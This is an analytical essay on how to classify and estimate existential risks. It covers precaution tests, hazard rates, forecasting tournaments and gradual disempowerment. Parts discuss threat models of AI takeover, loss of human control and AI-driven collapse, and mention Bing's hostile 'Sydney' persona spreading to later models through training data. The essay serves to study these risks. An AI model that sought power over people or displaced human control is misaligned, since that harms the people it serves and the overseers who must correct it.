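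The hope also has a ceiling that the warning lacks. AI can't prevent more extinction than would otherwise occur. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1% chance of extinction this century. If advanced AI adds a 2% risk of its own, building it makes extinction more likely even if it removes every other threat. If the chance without AI is 10%, on the other hand, an AI that cuts it in half does more good than harm. So the result depends on estimates that the tests can't provide. (It also depends on the choice. Building AI later might keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the danger, whereas never building it would give up the benefit altogether.)

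The result of the test of alternative causes depends on who is making the decision. A company can argue that if it doesn't build a dangerous system, a rival will, so the harm is about as plausible either way. This may defeat the case against that company building the system. But every company can make the same argument, and there would be no danger from AI if none of them built such a system. A government or group of governments that could stop all of them can't make this argument.

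The test also helps identify which feature of AI is dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. If he is right, people might use a perfectly obedient system to cause a catastrophe, so preventing a loss of control would not be enough to make AI safe.

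AI meets all three criteria of seriousness. It is new, people can copy it anywhere, and they are connecting it to economies and computer networks that nobody fully understands. Hypothetical retrospection is a way of judging courses of action, so it can't be used to judge AI in general. A rush to build would be hard to defend after a catastrophe, especially one that followed years of visible incidents, and so would a permanent ban if people later learned that safe systems had been possible and could have cured the diseases they were dying of.

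### Could values get worse for a thousand years?

Suppose someone warns that human values will gradually change for the worse over the next thousand years. This warning fails the test of alternative causes as an objection to settling other planets, reforming schools or building AI, because values will presumably change whether or not people do any one of these things.

Values could also drift for the better. In England, people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century, and now hardly anyone does. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of that century. Both examples come from *Future value change* (Hopster 2022). Many people today would call both changes improvements. If improvement is as plausible as decline and would matter as much, the warning fails the test of alternative effects too.

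Whether improvement is as plausible, however, depends on the standard. People can only judge future values by the ones they hold now. Some changes would be improvements by that standard, such as people becoming better at living up to what they already believe. But a thousand years of more or less random change would probably take values far from ours, and most of the possible results would look worse to us. Our descendants might think our values are worse than theirs. We can't draw a conclusion from the test until we decide whose standard to use, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to probability.

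Hopster offers another way to judge the warning. He thinks a possibility is realistic only if it fits with what people already know and has some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. The philosopher John Danaher gives the example of a world in which people consider nothing good except the pleasure of scratching one's knee. Nothing strictly rules out such a world, but it lacks any positive support.

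By this standard, large changes in values are realistic, since they have happened many times. A change in values that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential has no precedent and no obvious mechanism, because the forces that made values worse could presumably make them better again. Hopster suggests that values often change in response to the problems that societies face. That might help someone anticipate changes over the next few decades, but nobody can predict which problems societies will face in the year 3000.

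A narrower version of the warning holds up better because it passes the test of alternative causes. Suppose a world government acquired tools that let it control what everyone learned and punish all dissent. Those tools could keep bad values in place, and people could refuse to build them. The warning is a reasonable objection to such tools, and it could also be an objection to some attempts to stop values from drifting. If the English had made their values permanent in 1900, their treatment of children born outside marriage would have become permanent too.

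### Turning "if" into "then"

A possibility can also gain more weight than it deserves just because people discuss its consequences. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes how a writer begins with something that might be possible, goes on to a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end of the sentence treats the possibility as an expected event.

One of Nordmann's examples is life extension. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to consider whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some advocates suggest that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. In another example, patients with brain implants could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. From this, the draft minutes of a workshop projected that patients would reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann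 objected that selecting letters by concentrating is very different from transmitting a thought, so progress in the first might not lead to the second.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a technology will ever work, and an 80% chance that it would cause a disaster if it did. The chance of a disaster by this route is then 4%. If writers begin by assuming that the technology works, they will discuss the 80%, and readers may remember only that figure.

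Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first established that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. The warning didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough or an entirely new ability. He also thinks ethical concern is scarce. In 2009 he and Arie Rip complained that ethicists were worrying about mind-reading machines while mostly overlooking brain stimulation that could already alter a patient's mood or personality.

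Nordmann goes too far when he discusses AI. He quotes Bostrom as saying that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI depends on a big assumption that could be false, so the alternative is worth considering. Nordmann accuses him of treating uncertainty as if it made the two outcomes equally probable. But considering a possibility doesn't require thinking it is as likely as not. Nordmann called this future "incredible", and less than twenty years later companies are running AI agents that can break into computer networks. He was right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to expect something, but it is just as poor a reason to rule it out.

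### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

An "if" can keep its proper probability and still cause trouble when the stakes are large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your money and promises something enormous in return. Say he wants £10 and claims that he will use magic to save a thousand trillion lives. You think there is only one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. Your expected gain is

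10¹⁵ lives × 10⁻¹² = 1,000 lives

which seems well worth £10. If you reply that the true probability is a thousand times lower, he can promise to save a million times as many people.

The obvious reply is that the stranger might equally well save those people only if you refuse. Under Hansson's test of alternative effects, that reply is enough, because you can't tell which possibility is more plausible. But if you multiply probabilities by stakes, and you think the stranger's promise is even 1% more likely to be true than its opposite, you still expect to save about ten lives by paying. The test protects you from the mugger by treating possibilities as equally plausible when you can't tell which is more so, which means it sometimes ignores a small but real difference.

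Another response is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but applying the threshold to each risk separately can hide a large total risk made up of many small ones, such as separate routes to the same catastrophe. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, opposes any rule that always excludes a certain type of information, because what people can safely ignore depends on the decision.

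Very small probabilities are also hard to trust. Hansson cites an influential 1975 report that predicted core damage once in every 20,000 reactor-years. After about 15,000 reactor-years, there had been ten cases, or roughly one in every 1,500. If engineers can be wrong by a factor of 13 about machines they designed, we can learn little from an estimate of one in a trillion for the end of the world, except that somebody thinks it very unlikely. This is a problem both for people who use such an estimate to dismiss a threat and for people who multiply it by an astronomical number of lives.

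Critics sometimes treat all concern about existential risk as Pascal's mugging. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that justifying work on such risks requires distinguishing a chance of success of around 10⁻¹⁵ from one of around 10⁻⁵⁰, which nobody can do. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that he gave no good reason to put the chance of doing useful safety research below one in a hundred. An estimate like Carlsmith's 5% may be wrong, but people insure against risks of that size. A single donor or researcher may still have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but so does a single voter. The comparison with the mugger is much fairer for the thousand-year drift of values, where the case for concern depends almost entirely on the size of the possible loss.

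### Dangers that nobody had yet proved

Ignoring every unproven possibility would exclude real dangers, though it would be the simplest defence against all of this. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. People may go on being exposed while the scientists wait.

In the early 1980s, countries around the world banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. The danger was real, and they were right not to wait for certainty. But Hansson points out that many countries kept the lifetime ban long after blood tests had made it unnecessary. Biologists did better when they first learned to modify DNA. In July 1974 they paused the experiments that worried them, studied the dangers, and agreed the following February to resume with safeguards.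 It was reasonable to have those fears at first and to give them up later, though some activists still hold them.

Other writers, including the philosophers Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, whom Hansson quotes, want to put the burden of proof on sceptics. Lin and Allhoff note that people once thought telephones, aeroplanes and rockets impossible or impractical, and suggest that it may be prudent to treat most possibilities as reasonable until someone proves otherwise. But they list only ideas that succeeded and omit those that people rightly thought impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

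Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that a heavy burden of proof on either side leads to extreme conclusions. He would rather weigh costs and benefits by their probabilities, and he thinks this still justifies great caution about new technologies that could transform the world. Some defenders of precaution prefer a minimum standard of evidence that a harm must meet before it counts as a real possibility. Hopster (2021) notes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that critics doubt whether anyone can set such a standard without creating new problems.

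The visitor with the pistol doesn't need a standard of evidence or a probability, because he loses nothing by putting the gun down. Giving up a technology that might cure diseases could lead to many deaths, so people deciding whether to give it up need at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it could come.

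## Estimating when a threat could strike and how likely it is

A hazard rate combines probability with timing. It is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the rate h stays the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

where (1 − h)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all n years.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which Bostrom notes is equivalent to 9.5% over a century. The review's economists were deciding how much weight to give future benefits and needed some figure for the chance that nobody would be alive to enjoy them, but they had not measured the rate.

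Other estimates are far lower or somewhat higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used how long the genus *Homo* has survived to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6, which would be 0.18% a year if the risk stayed constant.

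| Yearly rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural causes, upper limit) | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% (Stern Review) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.18% (Ord's 1 in 6 per century) | 1.8% | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 1% (for comparison) | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |

A constant rate becomes harder to believe the further ahead you apply it. Uncertainty about the rate matters little over a century but greatly over 10,000 years. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. But suppose you think the true rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. Your estimate of the risk is still 0.1% for next year, and it is 9.1% for the century, but you would give humanity at least a 50% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

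### How the horizon changes the class

A threat with a constant hazard rate, such as an asteroid impact, could strike this year, so strictly speaking it is near-term on any horizon. Making a shorter list of near-term threats requires a minimum probability, such as 1%. A threat with a rate of 0.05% a year has a 0.5% chance of striking within ten years and a 1.5% chance within thirty, so it makes the list only on the longer horizon, although the threat itself is the same.

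The choice of horizon matters more for a threat that depends on something nobody has built. If a dangerous technology can't exist before 2050, the threat is long-run on a twenty-year horizon and near-term on a thirty-year one, so two people can agree on every fact about it and still classify it differently.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition lasts, from step risks, which come from passing through a transition once. The danger from asteroids is a state risk because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely a large one is to hit. The danger from nuclear arsenals is another, since it continues as long as countries keep the weapons.

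The arrival of AI that outperforms people is the usual example of a step risk. If the transition carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, a constant rate of 0.22% a year gives the same total over a century but wrongly spreads the risk evenly across those years.

| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.22% a year | 2.2% | 6.5% | 20% |
| Transition in year 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
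| Transition in year 60 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The constant rate also keeps adding risk after the transition is over, when people who came through it safely no longer face that danger. If the catastrophe would follow soon after the transition, a better formula is

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(transition by year T) × P(catastrophe | transition)

This separates a forecast of timing from a judgement of danger. People who give different figures for AI risk may disagree about either.

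Many threats combine transition risk and state risk. Once very capable AI exists, people could misuse it in any later year, so the transition to it may also begin a new state risk.

### Where the estimates come from

Past frequencies are the best basis for an estimate when there are enough events to count, but they can still be imprecise. Estimates for eruptions on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. Humanity's record of surviving natural disasters has weaknesses too. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's warning that it is little help in predicting how a natural disaster would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Bostrom adds that the record may make the risk look lower than it is, because nobody would be here to study a history in which humanity had died out. There is no such record for new technologies.

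Near misses can help you estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But to turn such incidents into a yearly rate of war, you have to estimate how likely each one was to lead to war. If there were ten in eighty years, the rate would be about 0.25% a year if each had a 2% chance of leading to war, and 2.5% a year if each had a 20% chance.

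Eighty years without a war is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. The chance of going that long without one is 45% if the risk is 1% a year and 92% if it is 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

Models are useful when scientists understand the process well. Before physicists started up a heavy-ion collider in New York, published estimates of the chance that it would cause a global catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Bostrom argues that for figures this small, most of the danger may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 10,000, the total chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the model's estimate.

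For the threats people worry about most, there is little to use except expert judgement. A 2008 poll of people who studied global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction before 2100, but Bostrom, who helped run it, calls it informal and not necessarily representative. In a later survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

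Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the field has no established way to compare risks that rest on different amounts of evidence. A single list can include one percentage based on a count of asteroids and another based on someone's opinion about AI. The two look comparable, even though the opinion-based one could change completely after a conversation.

### Ord's estimates, including one for the unforeseen

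In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He offers these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Thorstad has argued that some of them, including the one for engineered pandemics, are too high.

Ord gives a separate estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity, which is the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics and about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. If this risk were the same every year, it would come to about 1% over thirty years.

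There is a reasonable case for including some such figure, because a total that leaves out unforeseen threats is too low. A 1930 list of the greatest threats to humanity would have left out nuclear weapons, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed may plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction.

But the figure isn't based on a specific pathway to disaster, so no one can check the steps or say what would lower it. It covers all unforeseen dangers together and can't support any particular worry. Someone who fears a vaguely imagined technology can't apply Ord's 1 in 30 to it, because once they name the technology, it is no longer unforeseen and needs its own evidence.

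### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to estimate threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say about distant events.

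The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported in 2023 that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Neither outcome is the same as an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe here meant that more than 10% of all people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 were left.

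The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these medians:

| AI causes ... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Medians don't show how widely individual forecasters disagreed. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the tournament's forecasts of the probability of extinction by AI before the end of 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who gave exactly zero.

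Part of the disagreement was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and still six times after it, so most of the gap seems to come from how dangerous each group thought AGI would be.

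In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially moved the other in four months of debate, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

It is tempting to trust the superforecasters because of their record, and they were also better at predicting other people's answers. But Hadshar points out that this advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and have spent a lot of time talking to each other. The experts may have been unusual as well. According to readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. And some other successful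 forecasters are much more worried: a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites a group called Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. (A takeover need not kill everyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the ones for extinction.)

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In a related survey, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, but nobody had tested this.

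### Newer forecasts

The tournament took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, so its AI figures are now mainly a record of what people thought in 2022. The institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that answers new questions regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, with the same definition of catastrophe. These are the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe:

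| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

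The rapid figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year from 2030 to 2050 and about 0.1% a year from 2050 to 2100. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but you would expect the rate to fall if much of the danger came from the transition and some remained afterwards.

Both rows are forecasts made on an assumption. To get an overall estimate, you would also need the probability of each scenario.

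### Is AI a near-term threat?

Even the slower forecasts of 2026 put AGI within many people's lifetimes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' middle date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' middle date was 2047.

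Experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI will be developed at some point, but people often report it without that condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI will ever be developed gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Shorter timelines include a warning from researchers at Anthropic of possible extinction within a decade. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts the arrival of superintelligence, usually a higher bar than AGI. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. Both forecasters therefore allowed for a wait of more than a century, though they are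 known for short timelines.

If AGI could bring about a permanent loss of human control soon after it arrived, AI is a near-term threat on a thirty-year horizon by either side's forecasts. On a ten-year horizon, whether it counts as near-term depends on which forecast you accept. If the transition to AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the risk by 2036 is less than 2% on the panel's timing, but 10% for someone certain that AGI will arrive by then. Neither forecast makes the threat less speculative, because an early date for AGI is not evidence for the later steps of the pathway.

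Recent results give some support to faster timelines. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would take. All three groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### How accurate are forecasts decades ahead?

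The tournament's earliest questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants also overestimated green technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

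Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. People's accuracy on these questions did not correlate with how likely they thought extinction was, so the results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

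Very few studies have tested forecasts over longer periods. In a 2023 study of slow-moving changes in world politics, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, and his colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes than for nuclear weapons. Some forecasts over 25 years are therefore worth having, at least when experts know the subject and the world changes slowly, but neither condition holds very well for forecasts of what AI will do to humanity.

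Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find nearer events that indicate how distant ones will turn out. Forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate. A comment on *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* mentions forecasters who joked about betting low on existential questions because nobody would be left to score them if they were wrong.

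### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none for the extinction of humanity by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will affect society. The third is personal judgement, which they thought was only a feeling expressed as a number. They added that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

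Defenders of these forecasts reply that judgement often works for one-off events, such as elections and wars, and that good forecasters can prove their skill over many questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this doesn't work for very unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters consider a hundred unrelated disasters. The first gives each a 1% chance and the second gives each 0.01%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 99% if the second is. If none happens, the result therefore favours the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred.

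Bostrom replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. A government that ignores the numbers still has to decide whether to act, and its decision will depend on some view of how likely the danger is. Writing that view down as a probability at least lets other people see it and argue with it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the figures for extinction. A government can't use estimates that run from one in a million to 37% to decide how much to spend or what to forbid, and taking the median hides how widely they differ. Their objection is weaker for forecasts of nearer and more common events, which people can check. In its 2026 survey of risks, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave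 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2035, early enough for many of the forecasters to find out whether they were right.

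## Slow threats that have begun but whose end is unclear

Some threats are hard to forecast because they have no obvious event to predict. Companies already let automated systems recommend products, trade shares and plan deliveries. If people keep handing over decisions, they may eventually be unable to take them back, but nobody can say when that would happen or how anyone would recognise it.

A slow threat that has already begun can't be classed as near-term or long-run, because both terms depend on when the irreversible step could come, which is unclear. It is only partly speculative, since anyone can observe its early steps. People can mistake those steps for proof of the whole sequence, or dismiss even the early steps as imaginary because the end is unknown.

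### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms that weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

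The smaller harms include disinformation, hacking, surveillance and job losses, and they can make each other worse. People who have seen hundreds of convincing fake videos may ignore a genuine warning during a cyberattack, so the attack does more damage. A government that watches its citizens more closely may provoke resistance, and then respond with more surveillance.

A threshold is the point beyond which a small disturbance causes a very large change. Suppose ten power stations share a load equally, and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other nine carry about 89 and the power stays on. If each carries 95, one failure leaves the others with nearly 106, so they all fail too. The threshold is therefore a load of 90 per station. As the load rises from 80 to 89, customers notice nothing, but the grid is losing its ability to survive a failure. Past 90, the failure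 of a single station, which would have been harmless earlier, shuts down the whole grid.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

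Unlike the load a power station can carry, the amount of unemployment or distrust a society can bear is unknown. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of these thresholds for later work. Until someone supplies them, her hypothesis is hard to test, because a society that hasn't collapsed could be far below its threshold or close to it.

She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. These connections help explain how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from most of the disruption COVID-19 caused.

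### Failing harvests

Risks can accumulate without any help from AI. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers have concentrated on spectacular events and neglected slower combinations of ordinary failures. They propose the formula

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

where the hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet.

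The food supply shows how this works. In 2010, Russia banned grain exports after a severe drought, and world wheat prices rose sharply. The drought was the hazard. Low grain stocks and governments' readiness to ban exports make the world vulnerable, and the people who depend on imported grain are exposed. Suppose each factor grows by half over several decades. None of these changes would look like the end of the world, but together they would make the risk 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as large. (The formula is more a way of thinking than a measurement, since vulnerability has no natural unit.)

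This pathway could lead to a terrible famine if several major harvests failed at once. But the survivors could plant again, and there is no obvious reason they would keep failing forever. The greater existential danger may be indirect. Liu and his co-authors worry that lesser troubles could damage the international cooperation needed to prevent other catastrophes. A famine might make nuclear war more likely, for example, but a careful estimate of the risk of nuclear war should already include wars that begin this way.

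### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human control that requires neither a power-seeking AI nor a sudden collapse. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them deliberately by voting or boycotting companies, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

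In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. Managers might not want to hand over control to AI, but a company that kept people in charge of every decision could lose to faster rivals.

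States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people some power even under a dictatorship, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that lived off taxes on AI profits and kept order with machines would need less cooperation from its citizens.

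Cultures have also depended on people, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says believed in no violence and no sex. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, an idea might flourish even though it harmed everyone who adopted it.

Losses in one system could speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades to protect its business. Taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs can also increase the danger, because it makes those people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

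People might lose some influence before anyone is out of work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still nominally doing it.

### Which links have evidence?

The evidence is much better for the early links than for the later ones.

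| Link | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the work | Firms are adopting AI at a growing rate | AI will replace people in nearly all work |
| States serve people less when they need them less | Some states that live off oil | The same will happen in established democracies |
| AI systems spread ideas that harm people | A chatbot persona that later models could reproduce | Culture will turn against human interests |
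| Losses in one system speed losses in others | Companies have used their wealth to influence law and culture | These effects will overwhelm the checks on them |
| People can never regain their influence | None | The whole link |

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that official statistics show AI adoption accelerating among firms, but concludes that an economy run largely by AI agents is not yet an established fact. A firm can also adopt AI and still employ as many people as before.

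The evidence about states comes mainly from countries that earn much of their income from oil and so can rely less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, where the need for an educated workforce helped bring about democracy within two generations. But Norway grew rich from oil and stayed a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were well established before the oil arrived. Democracies that later get much of their income from AI might stay democratic for the same reason.

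The best example for culture is a small one from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same persona with little prompting. But people did most of the spreading, and by the paper's own account the harm was small.

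### When a diffuse worry becomes an identified threat

A worry about where society is heading deserves promotion to an identified threat when its supporters can provide four things:

- **A named mechanism.** They can say what causes what.
- **A measurable indicator.** Something that people can observe would change as the threat grew.
- **A direction that observation could contradict.** Some possible results would count against the worry.
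- **A reason why correction would fail.** They can explain why people would not notice the problem and fix it.

The thousand-year drift of values is speculative because nobody has described what would make values permanently worse. Gradual disempowerment does have a specific mechanism, in which people lose influence as AI makes them less necessary.

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking this threat through labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material comes from AI. Average wages would be a poor indicator because, in one simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with the theory being either true or false. Labour's share of GDP is a better indicator, but it measures how people earn their money rather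 than how much influence they have, and people could live off investments and still control their government.

The mechanism implies that as governments depend less on people, they will serve them less. Suppose labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 40% over fifteen years, but governments remain just as responsive to voters. You might give this outcome a 30% chance if the mechanism is powerful and an 80% chance if it is weak. If you started with even odds that it is powerful, the odds would now be 3 to 8, so your confidence would fall from 50% to 27%. Supporters could always reply that the effect takes longer to appear, so they should say in advance how long they expect it to take.

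The last criterion is the hardest to meet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of "irreversible entanglement", in which essential infrastructure can't run without AI and people lose the skills they would need to take over. A country that removed AI from its armed forces might also be unable to defend itself. These are good reasons to expect correction to be difficult, but people sometimes make changes despite such difficulties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it.

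Gradual disempowerment is therefore an identified threat to most people's influence over the economy and government. Calling it an existential threat assumes that the loss would be permanent, which nobody has shown.

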